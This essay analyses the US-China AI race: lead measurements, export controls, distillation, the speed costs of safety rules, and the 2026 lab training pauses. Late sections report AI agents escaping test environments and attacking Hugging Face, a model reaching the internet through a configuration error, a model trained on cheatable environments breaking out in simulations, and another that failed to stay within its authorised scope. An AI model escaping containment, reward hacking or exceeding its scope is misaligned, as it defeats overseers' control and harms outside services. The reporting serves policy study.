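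Wang prefers to say that each country needs to "win the AI future". He wants the United States to generate more power, revive manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI, because he thinks China could do better once computing power stops being the main constraint. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also treats large-scale deployment and public trust as the true measure of success.

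If there is no race, a legislator can ignore a domestic rule's effect on national standing, or treat it as an ordinary economic cost. If there are several races, the legislator still has to ask which of them the rule affects and by how much, which is the weak form of the separability claim. Wang's phrase does not protect a rule by itself, because an opponent of hospital AI regulation could say that it prevents America from winning the future as easily as they could say that it makes America lose the race. Wang's underlying point would help the legislator, because if success depends on many things over a long period, one delay rarely decides the outcome.

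### If superhuman AI is near

The case changes if AI systems will soon do most research themselves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the normal rate. Spillover might still let China catch up within months, but it would be much further behind in the meantime. Short leads would therefore be less reassuring than they are today, and the behaviour of customers would hardly matter to someone worried about military defeat. The claim that there is no finish line would be the least secure of the four.

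Alexander argues that people are inconsistent when they dismiss the danger of AI escaping human control because AI is just another technology, then refuse to slow down because the race is vital. In his view, only a system that improved itself to godlike power almost overnight would create a true race, and nobody would have time to make such a system safe. This argument works well against anyone who holds both opinions, but it leaves out a middle case in which AI progress speeds up tenfold over several years. Developers might then have enough time to keep control, and a lead could still matter a great deal.

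Rendall and colleagues deal better with that possibility because they do not need to show that the prize is imaginary. They argue that a race to superintelligence would carry three risks: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war (possibly a nuclear one), and humans might lose control of the AI, in which case no country would win.

War could break out because AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might misjudge its strength. A country might also attack first if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage. The paper gives reasons to doubt that a government would attack first. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed state would be extremely dangerous. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take similar risks if it saw signs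 that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

A race makes loss of control more likely by taking time and money from alignment research and by making cooperation on safety harder. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues cite these dangers in criticising Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety. The plan depends on China not attacking before the United States finished, on Washington then being able to persuade or force Beijing to accept its terms without unacceptable losses, and on American leaders making safety a priority once they were ahead. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would make safety a priority.

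They show that racing is dangerous, but domestic rules can still conflict with staying ahead of China. Suppose a rule makes American AI safer but slows its development. It reduces the chance that American developers lose control and may increase the chance that China reaches superintelligence first. Someone who thinks human extinction is at least as bad as Chinese dominance should support the rule if it lowers the total chance of extinction, including extinction caused by a Chinese system that escapes control, by at least as many percentage points as it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. Nobody knows these figures, and people who fear China most will probably estimate them differently from people who fear AI most.

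The claim that framing can create a race matters more under these assumptions, because such a race would be far more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet clearly racing to superintelligence, and they note that selling H200 chips to China is hardly what Washington would do in an all-out race. If they are right, the United States has some room to slow down and good reason not to provoke China into racing.

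They also recommend work that would help whether or not China is racing. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so a country that discovers how to align one has a reason to share the method. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If a domestic rule required American laboratories to do more alignment research and publish what they safely could, that knowledge would likewise spill over to China.

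## How far ahead the United States is, and how long a lead lasts

The argument for light rules and the plan to use a lead for caution both depend on the size of the American lead. Recent estimates range from a couple of weeks to about nine months, largely because researchers measure different things. Some compare each country's best models, some compare a single pair, and some compare models that anyone can download with models that companies keep to themselves. Researchers also test different skills and report the gap as either a length of time or a difference in scores.

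### The main measurements

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April 2025, five months before Qwen3-Max came out. However, a single pair of models is a poor guide because the scores are imprecise, and the margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153.

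The US government tests Chinese models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

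*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 12 times as high.

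The gap varied greatly by subject. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek solved 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 100 per cent. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On hacking challenges, DeepSeek scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent.

DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were only two months old. One reason CAISI's result differs is that it used some non-public tests, so a developer could not have trained on the questions. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick those that favoured American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* still suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and points out that the gap is widening in CAISI's figures but roughly steady in those of Artificial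 Analysis, an independent testing firm.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), concluded instead that the gap "has effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent. According to a summary from Fudan University, that figure compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, on Arena in March 2026. Arena is a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess.

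A percentage gap between such ratings means little, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. The best models had ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. Under the usual chess formula, users would then prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent. Arena's voters also ask many everyday questions that both models answer well, so Stanford's figure is weak evidence about difficult software or hacking, though it is good evidence that Chinese models are nearly as pleasant to use as American ones.

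Other percentages are also hard to compare. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent. The two figures may come from different tests, so they don't show that China halved the gap over the summer.

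### Why months and points can disagree

A lag in months is roughly the gap in points divided by the number of points the frontier gains each month. If a Chinese laboratory is eight points behind and the frontier rises by one point a month, the laboratory is eight months behind. If the frontier speeds up to two points a month and the laboratory keeps pace, it is only four months behind, although its model is still eight points weaker than the best American one. When progress is accelerating, a shorter lag in months does not necessarily mean that the follower is catching up.

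Progress also comes in jumps, so the same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time. In 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about eight points, but OpenAI released them roughly eight months apart.

Old tests can also understate the lead. Once a follower solves 97 per cent of a test's problems, the leader can score at most three percentage points higher, however much better it is at harder work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era and that using one fixed set for all years is a mistake. Easy tests make the gaps between recent models look too small, and very hard tests hide the gaps between early ones.

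Whether it is better to measure the lead in months or in capabilities depends on the decision. Someone planning a pause needs to know how many months a rival would take to catch up, while someone preparing for cyberattacks needs to know what the stronger model can do that the weaker one can't. A lead stated in months doesn't include that information.

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones differs from China's lag behind the United States, though journalists and officials often treat them as the same. Open-weight models and Chinese models overlap a good deal, because the best open-weight models have recently been Chinese. But Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service, and OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b. If an American company released a much stronger open-weight model, the gap between open and closed models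 would shrink even if no Chinese laboratory had made any progress.

Estimates for open-weight models also depend heavily on the test. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably a better guide to how models handle new problems, because developers may have trained on the public questions or close copies of them.

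The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) quotes the finding in *Import AI 465* and adds that the gap was somewhat longer on extended attacks against simulated networks. Barry later measured a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

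### Compute, capital and talent

American firms control about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese firms, by Colin Kahl's figures. The gap is even larger between some individual models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, roughly 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10^25 Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, though it calls both estimates speculative. Yet Grok 4 scored only about two points higher than Qwen3-Max on Epoch's index, so a follower can evidently get close to a leader with far less compute.

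Laboratories need compute for much more than one large training run. They use it to try out ideas and serve customers, and they need more and more of it for post-training, the later stages in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. A laboratory short of chips can copy a finished method, but it has to run fewer experiments of its own.

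The difference in capital is similarly large. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. American companies also earn more from their models, and this revenue pays for the next generation of chips and training runs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that in the long run the contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability.

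Talent is probably the least secure of the three advantages, because researchers can move and take what they know with them. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Most have stayed, and Chinese laboratories remain small. DeepSeek employed a twentieth as many people as Anthropic at the end of 2025. But migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, by Stanford's count.

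### Export controls in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records on 19 November 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A New York Times investigation found that other approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's armed forces.

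None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals show how much compute the administration was willing to let China buy, rather than how much China received. If the shipments resumed, they could quickly reduce the American advantage.

Smuggling gets around the controls altogether. In the most prominent case, the Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators find, so estimates of the total are very uncertain.

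A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Because the chips never enter China, a rule against shipping them there does not prevent this. The Straits Times reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using illegally obtained Nvidia chips in this way, through Thailand. China's government has disputed the allegation, and Moonshot has not responded.

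On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule intended to close off this remote access. Its success will depend on whether cloud companies can identify their real customers, since a Chinese laboratory could rent through an intermediary in a third country. A bill pending in Congress also aims to curb remote access, and a statute would be harder for a later administration to reverse than a rule. Eleven days after the rule came out, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and measures against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

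### Where China is ahead

China leads in energy infrastructure, according to Stanford's index. As Qian argues, a shortage of advanced chips prevents China from using much of that electricity for AI today. The electricity would become much more valuable if Chinese factories learned to make enough good chips, or if Washington allowed their export to China. American companies have the chips but often wait for grid connections. Electricity may therefore matter little to the American lead over the next year but a good deal over the next decade.

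China already leads the United States in factory robotics, installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. American robot makers also depend on Chinese parts, and China's export restrictions on magnets have already affected Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. China files 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patents, though the number of filings is a poor measure of how useful the inventions are.

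Developers around the world build on Chinese open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, and about 70 per cent of the models that developers derived from existing ones since late 2023 were based on Qwen, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*. Some of those developers are American, including the coding company Cursor, which built its own model on a Chinese one.

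Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, were Chinese and open-weight. But popularity has not brought much income. A year earlier, closed providers had taken 96 per cent of the revenue from models on the same marketplace. People who download an open-weight model also may not have the hardware to run it. Mozilla's recommended setup for Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, far more than most people who download it own.

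Adoption across industry is harder to measure. Chan describes national programmes that aim to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, education and government services. The robot figures are better evidence of what factories have done, because the programmes show what officials want. These strengths could let China gain more from AI than the United States while its best models remain months behind. They would help those models catch up mainly if they brought China's laboratories more money or better training data.

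### How quickly others catch up

The best-known short lead is the four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek learned from o1 mainly that reasoning models were worth building.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, gives followers more than that. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The US government has since accused half a dozen Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", and China's government says the accusations are unfounded. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs to check its figures, and the company wants tighter controls on China. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. The Institute for Progress estimates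 that distillation roughly halves the American lead, but its estimate depends on a model of what compute alone would produce.

Knowledge also spreads through ordinary trade. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports, partly from rumour, that American data companies sell training material to Chinese laboratories. This may include reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts repeatedly while a program scores each attempt. Such sales could help the laboratories even without access to American models.

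To many Americans, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, seemed to end the US lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking and cost 40 per cent less. It trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's measure, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that China had caught up in frontier AI.

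A week after the release, the British and American governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious result, making the target run the attacker's own code, for 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

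These were preliminary tests in one field, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the result. A follower can copy only what the leader's model outputs, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks. Kimi K3 may therefore be within weeks of the frontier in the skills that American companies sell openly, but much further behind in one that they withhold.

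If Moonshot did use restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that compute no longer matters. It would show that a Chinese laboratory with good chips can nearly catch up, which is what supporters of export controls fear.

### What could make a lead last

Chips are the stronger of the two main reasons to expect a lasting lead, because they are much harder to copy than ideas. China would need years to reproduce the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and meanwhile each new generation of American chips lets American laboratories run more experiments. This advantage lasts only while export controls hold, so it depends partly on the White House and Congress.

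The other reason is recursive self-improvement, which could make a lead compound. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models already speed up their research, so the process helps followers too. The leader pulls away only if its better models speed up research by more than China gains from copying. A leader could make copying harder by using its best model internally for months before selling access to it, but it would give up revenue.

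Customer feedback may provide a smaller advantage of the same kind. Interconnects suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users. A company that publishes its weights sees little of how people use them on their own machines. Chinese companies with popular closed services could use the same method, so it favours closed developers more clearly than American ones.

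A simple calculation shows how much depends on the balance between copying and compounding. **The numbers are invented for illustration and are not a forecast.** Let one unit be the progress that American laboratories make in a month today, and let the United States start six units ahead, which is a lead of six months at the present pace. Chinese laboratories make 0.7 units of progress a month from their own research, so the American advantage in compute adds 0.3 units to the gap *G* each month. Copying closes a fraction *k* of the gap each month. Compounding adds a fraction *r*, because the more capable models speed up research by more. The gap a month later is then

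*G*′ = *G* + 0.3 − *kG* + *rG*

| Copying per month (*k*) | Compounding per month (*r*) | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 3.8 | 3.2 | Shrinks |
| 5% | 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | Holds |
| 10% | 5% | 6.0 | 6.0 | Holds |
| 5% | 5% | 9.6 | 13.2 | Grows steadily |
| 5% | 10% | 15.6 | 32.7 | Grows faster and faster |

When the copying rate *k* is higher than the compounding rate *r*, the gap settles at 0.3/(*k* − *r*), whatever its size at the start. Without compounding, cutting the copying rate from 10 to 5 per cent doubles the eventual gap from three units to six. If Washington then sold China enough chips to reduce the monthly advantage from 0.3 to 0.1, the gap would fall to two. Measures against distillation therefore protect the lead by lowering the copying rate, while chip controls protect it by maintaining the monthly advantage.

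The effect of a single delay also depends on the balance between copying and compounding. If the United States lost two units once, with copying at 5 per cent and no compounding, the gap would drop from six to four and recover to about 5.4 within two years. If compounding matched copying, the loss would stay at two units, and if compounding were stronger, the loss would grow.

Each unit is an amount of progress, so it equals a calendar month only at today's pace. If both countries advanced twice as fast, China could cover a gap of six units in three months. The gap in capability could therefore grow even while the lag in calendar time looked short.

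The record since 2023 best fits the rows in which the gap holds. Epoch's estimate of China's lag has moved between four and 14 months, and Artificial Analysis has found a fairly steady gap. But that record comes mostly from years when AI systems did little AI research, so it can't show how strong compounding will be now that they do more of it. The evidence for the last two rows would be clearer if the gap kept widening in both points and months on private tests, through several Chinese releases and while chip controls stayed the same.

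## What domestic rules cost in speed

Chinese models are about seven months behind, so a rule that delays American companies by three days poses a very different problem from one that delays them by half a year. Politicians who oppose a bill because of China seldom say how much delay it would cause, or what exactly it would slow down.

A rule can cost a company money, such as fees for outside auditors, and take up its engineers' and lawyers' time. It can also delay the release of a finished model or the development of a more capable one. Delayed development most directly affects who reaches superhuman AI first. Delayed release mainly affects sales and adoption, and spending money and staff time on compliance slows research only if the company diverts them from research.

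### Money and staff time

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated that safety laws add about 1 per cent to training costs. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and assumed that OpenAI would need $25 million for similar work. That is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times as high, which gives his 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for the next round of laws. With that total of 2 per cent, a company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

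The training cost is the uncertain number. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that this year's frontier training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a prediction of about $10 billion for the generation after 2024's models. One per cent of Alexander's lower figure is $250 million, which would be 2.5 per cent of a $10 billion training run and between 8 and 25 per cent of one that cost $1 billion to $3 billion.

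Even a large percentage can mean a fairly short delay, because AI progress depends on multiplying compute. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every equal multiplication of compute is worth the same amount of time, and a company pays for compliance by buying less compute, then

delay = *T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

where *T* is the time that a tenfold advantage is worth and *c* is the added cost as a fraction. Adding 2 per cent costs three to six days. Adding 25 per cent costs five to ten weeks, which is a serious loss from a seven-month lead. That upper figure is probably too high, since a company could also pay for tests out of the much larger sums it spends on things other than the final training run.

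Official estimates of staff time are small. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* cites the government's estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices chip smuggling, would take 333 hours in the first year, or about eight weeks of one person's work. Three chatbots asked to play compliance officers for the article estimated 280 hours (ChatGPT), 380 (Grok) and 1,140 (Claude). The article concludes that official figures tend to be too low, but ChatGPT's estimate was lower than the official one, and a chatbot's guess is weak evidence either way. The LessWrong version, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". But even if Claude's figure were several times too low, the work would occupy only a few people at a company with thousands.

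Cost estimates for SB 53 and the RAISE Act are scarce, so looking at what the laws require of companies is more useful. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, according to the National Law Review. The company can write the report while it prepares the release, and no waiting period follows. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out several stricter requirements from the vetoed SB 1047, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

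A second state's law slows companies less than the first if it requires the same documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Unclear wording can delay companies more than an extra report, because lawyers have to guess what it covers. Anthropic's Jack Clark, whose company generally supports regulation, complained that some of the RAISE Act's key definitions were too broad or unclear, according to Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. The act's supporters reply that it mostly writes into law promises the leading companies had already made. To the extent that they are right, the law barely slows those companies, since they would have done the work anyway.

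Much larger percentages appear in the debate, but they refer to a different kind of rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the European Union's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 per cent to an estimate that Laurer and colleagues made in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the act. An extra €400,000 could make a small company's hiring tool unviable, but it would be only 0.04 per cent of the cost of a €1 billion model.

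The total cost of a rule also depends on how many companies it covers. SB 53 covers about five to eight, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) examines AB 1018, a Californian bill on automated decisions with definitions so broad that the State Water Board warned it might cover Excel workbooks. Rinehart estimates, again with the help of chatbots, that the bill would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Even at the lower figure, the total for only a thousand firms would be $2 billion. This supports Alexander's view that, on competitive grounds, rules on the users of AI deserve more scrutiny than rules on its developers.

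### Why a test before release need not delay training

Testing a model before release delays customers' access to it but doesn't have to delay research. Once a company finishes training a model, its parameters stop changing, so testers can work on that fixed version while the chips and most of the researchers move on to the next model. The company's staff can also use the new model to write code and run experiments during the test.

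In August 2026, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, even though it had paused part of its training for several weeks at about the same time. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* was "pretty sure" that the model had finished training well beforehand and had spent the last few weeks being cleared for release.

A test can slow development if it needs the same security engineers as the next training run, or if the model fails and the company has to retrain it. If testing delays a model's release for long, the company also loses revenue it would have spent on chips. A rule would slow development most if it barred companies from using their own models internally until testing ended, because AI systems now do part of the research.

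A rule that also applied before release would cover a danger that a release test misses. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken out of a controlled test environment, and they also hacked four other services. A rule that applies only at release causes little delay partly because it doesn't cover earlier stages such as internal testing.

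### Three rules set against a seven-month lead

The three rules compared here are a 30-day test before release, a disclosure law and a six-month pause in frontier training. The comparison uses two leads: one in development, meaning what laboratories have built, and one in release, meaning what customers can use. **The results depend on these assumptions, several of which are guesses:**

- The United States starts seven months ahead in both development and release.
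- Every American frontier company obeys the rule, and China adopts nothing similar.
- The test holds back each new model for 30 days, while training and internal use continue.
- The disclosure law slows American development by 1 per cent. This is generous to the law's opponents, since it treats all of Alexander's 1 per cent as lost time.
- The pause stops development completely for six months, and work then resumes at its old speed.
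- Without copying, Chinese laboratories keep their speed. With copying, they lose half a month for every month that American models reach them late.

| Rule | Development lead after a year, no copying | Development lead, with copying | Release lead after a year, no copying | Release lead, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day test | 7.0 months | 7.5 months | 6.0 months | 6.5 months |
| Disclosure law | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
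| Six-month pause | 1.0 month | 4.0 months | 1.0 month | 4.0 months |

Customers get each model 30 days later than they otherwise would, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next, because each model waits while its successor is in training. If Chinese laboratories are copying American models, the wait even widens the American lead in development, since Chinese laboratories can't start copying a model until its release, while American laboratories can keep working during the wait. This holds only for copying that relies on released models, because a spy could steal a model's parameters before its release.

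The result changes a great deal if training has to stop during the test. For a company that releases a new model every three months, a one-month pause would stretch each cycle to four months and cut its output from four models a year to three. American progress would slow by a quarter, and the lead would fall to four months within a year if China did not depend on copying. So a legislator who cares about the race should worry more about whether training can continue during the test than about whether the test takes 20 days or 30.

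The disclosure law costs less than four days a year. At that rate it would take 58 years to use up the lead.

A six-month pause would reduce the seven-month US lead to one month if China can keep advancing on its own. The loss might be smaller, because companies could keep building data centres and developing ideas during the pause, then advance faster afterwards. It might be larger if AI systems were doing much of the research, because the pause would interrupt a process in which each advance speeds up the next.

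The least certain assumption is that each month of American delay slows China by half a month. If China were delayed nearly as long as the United States, which ChinaTalk describes as possible, the lead would still be close to seven months after the pause. However, a Chinese laboratory that has not yet learned all it can from existing American models can keep learning from them for a while after new ones stop arriving. China's reliance on copying may therefore protect the lead less during a 30-day wait than during a six-month pause.

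### China as a test case

China has regulated AI more heavily than the United States for several years, so its record gives some evidence of how rules affect speed. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations. The first, from 2021 onwards, dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Over the past two years the government has added measures on psychological harm to users, job losses and the labelling of AI-generated content.

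China's 2023 rules on generative AI had by far the greatest effect. Models must score at least 90 per cent on a test whose questions cover topics from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. Developers must also register their models with the government and screen their training data in a similar way.

Waiting for regulatory approval slowed some Chinese companies at first, and the gap with the United States seemed likely to widen. But by early 2025, DeepSeek's success had cut the value of American technology shares by hundreds of billions of dollars.

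Sheehan thinks policy matters much less than capital, talent and compute, so he does not credit the regulation for China's catch-up. He points out that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. He also expects American companies' greater capital and compute to help them whatever rules emerge.

He does think China's way of regulating limited how much the rules slowed AI development. Officials describe it as "small, fast, flexible". They issued narrow rules one at a time, reused tools from earlier rules, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to shape. When regulators began meeting companies in 2022, they had only a crude understanding of algorithms. After years of meetings, they understood the technology much better, and enforcement became more streamlined. The delays in a new rule's first months may therefore be a poor guide to the delays it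 causes later, when officials have more experience.

Heavy regulation and rapid progress can therefore coexist, but the rules may still cause delay. If the rules slowed Chinese development by a tenth between mid-2023 and mid-2026, the laboratories lost 3.6 months, or about half of their present lag, but still went from far behind to competitive.

The same rules might have hurt the United States more, partly because a leader has fewer rivals to learn from. A wait of several months for official approval also does more harm to a company whose whole business depends on selling the most capable model available than to one that competes on price. But Sheehan says the American measures under serious consideration are far less burdensome than China's.

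### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026, though no law required it. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which models practise scored tasks.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
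| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |

OpenAI's summer pauses followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown on 7 August and suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to holding back one of its own models over cyber concerns. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought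 "great cost and delays to frontier research". By 1 September it had restarted the largest run and was preparing to release Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI lost eleven days of training, but the work done during the pause somewhat improved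 security for the company and for everyone who uses Brotli.

Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring and stopped developing most new product features. During the April freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of its training environments, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It later deliberately trained a model on such environments, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic thinks the spring clean-up is a major reason its released models are unlikely to behave like that. If it is right, some of the time spent on the clean-up was not lost, because a company that finds faulty environments late has to repeat the training. In February Anthropic had already discarded three days of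 work on another model for a similar reason.

Customers noticed the slowdown mainly at OpenAI. In late September the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months later. The 11-day training pause can't explain the whole gap, since OpenAI already had a model that it chose not to release.

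No measure of the US lead over China shows an effect, but none would be expected to. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning total 25 days. Even if all its development had stopped for that long, the loss would be about 12 per cent of a seven-month lead, well within the range over which Epoch AI's estimate already varies. The national lead also depends on the best American model, whichever company makes it, so it shrinks less when one laboratory stops and another carries on.

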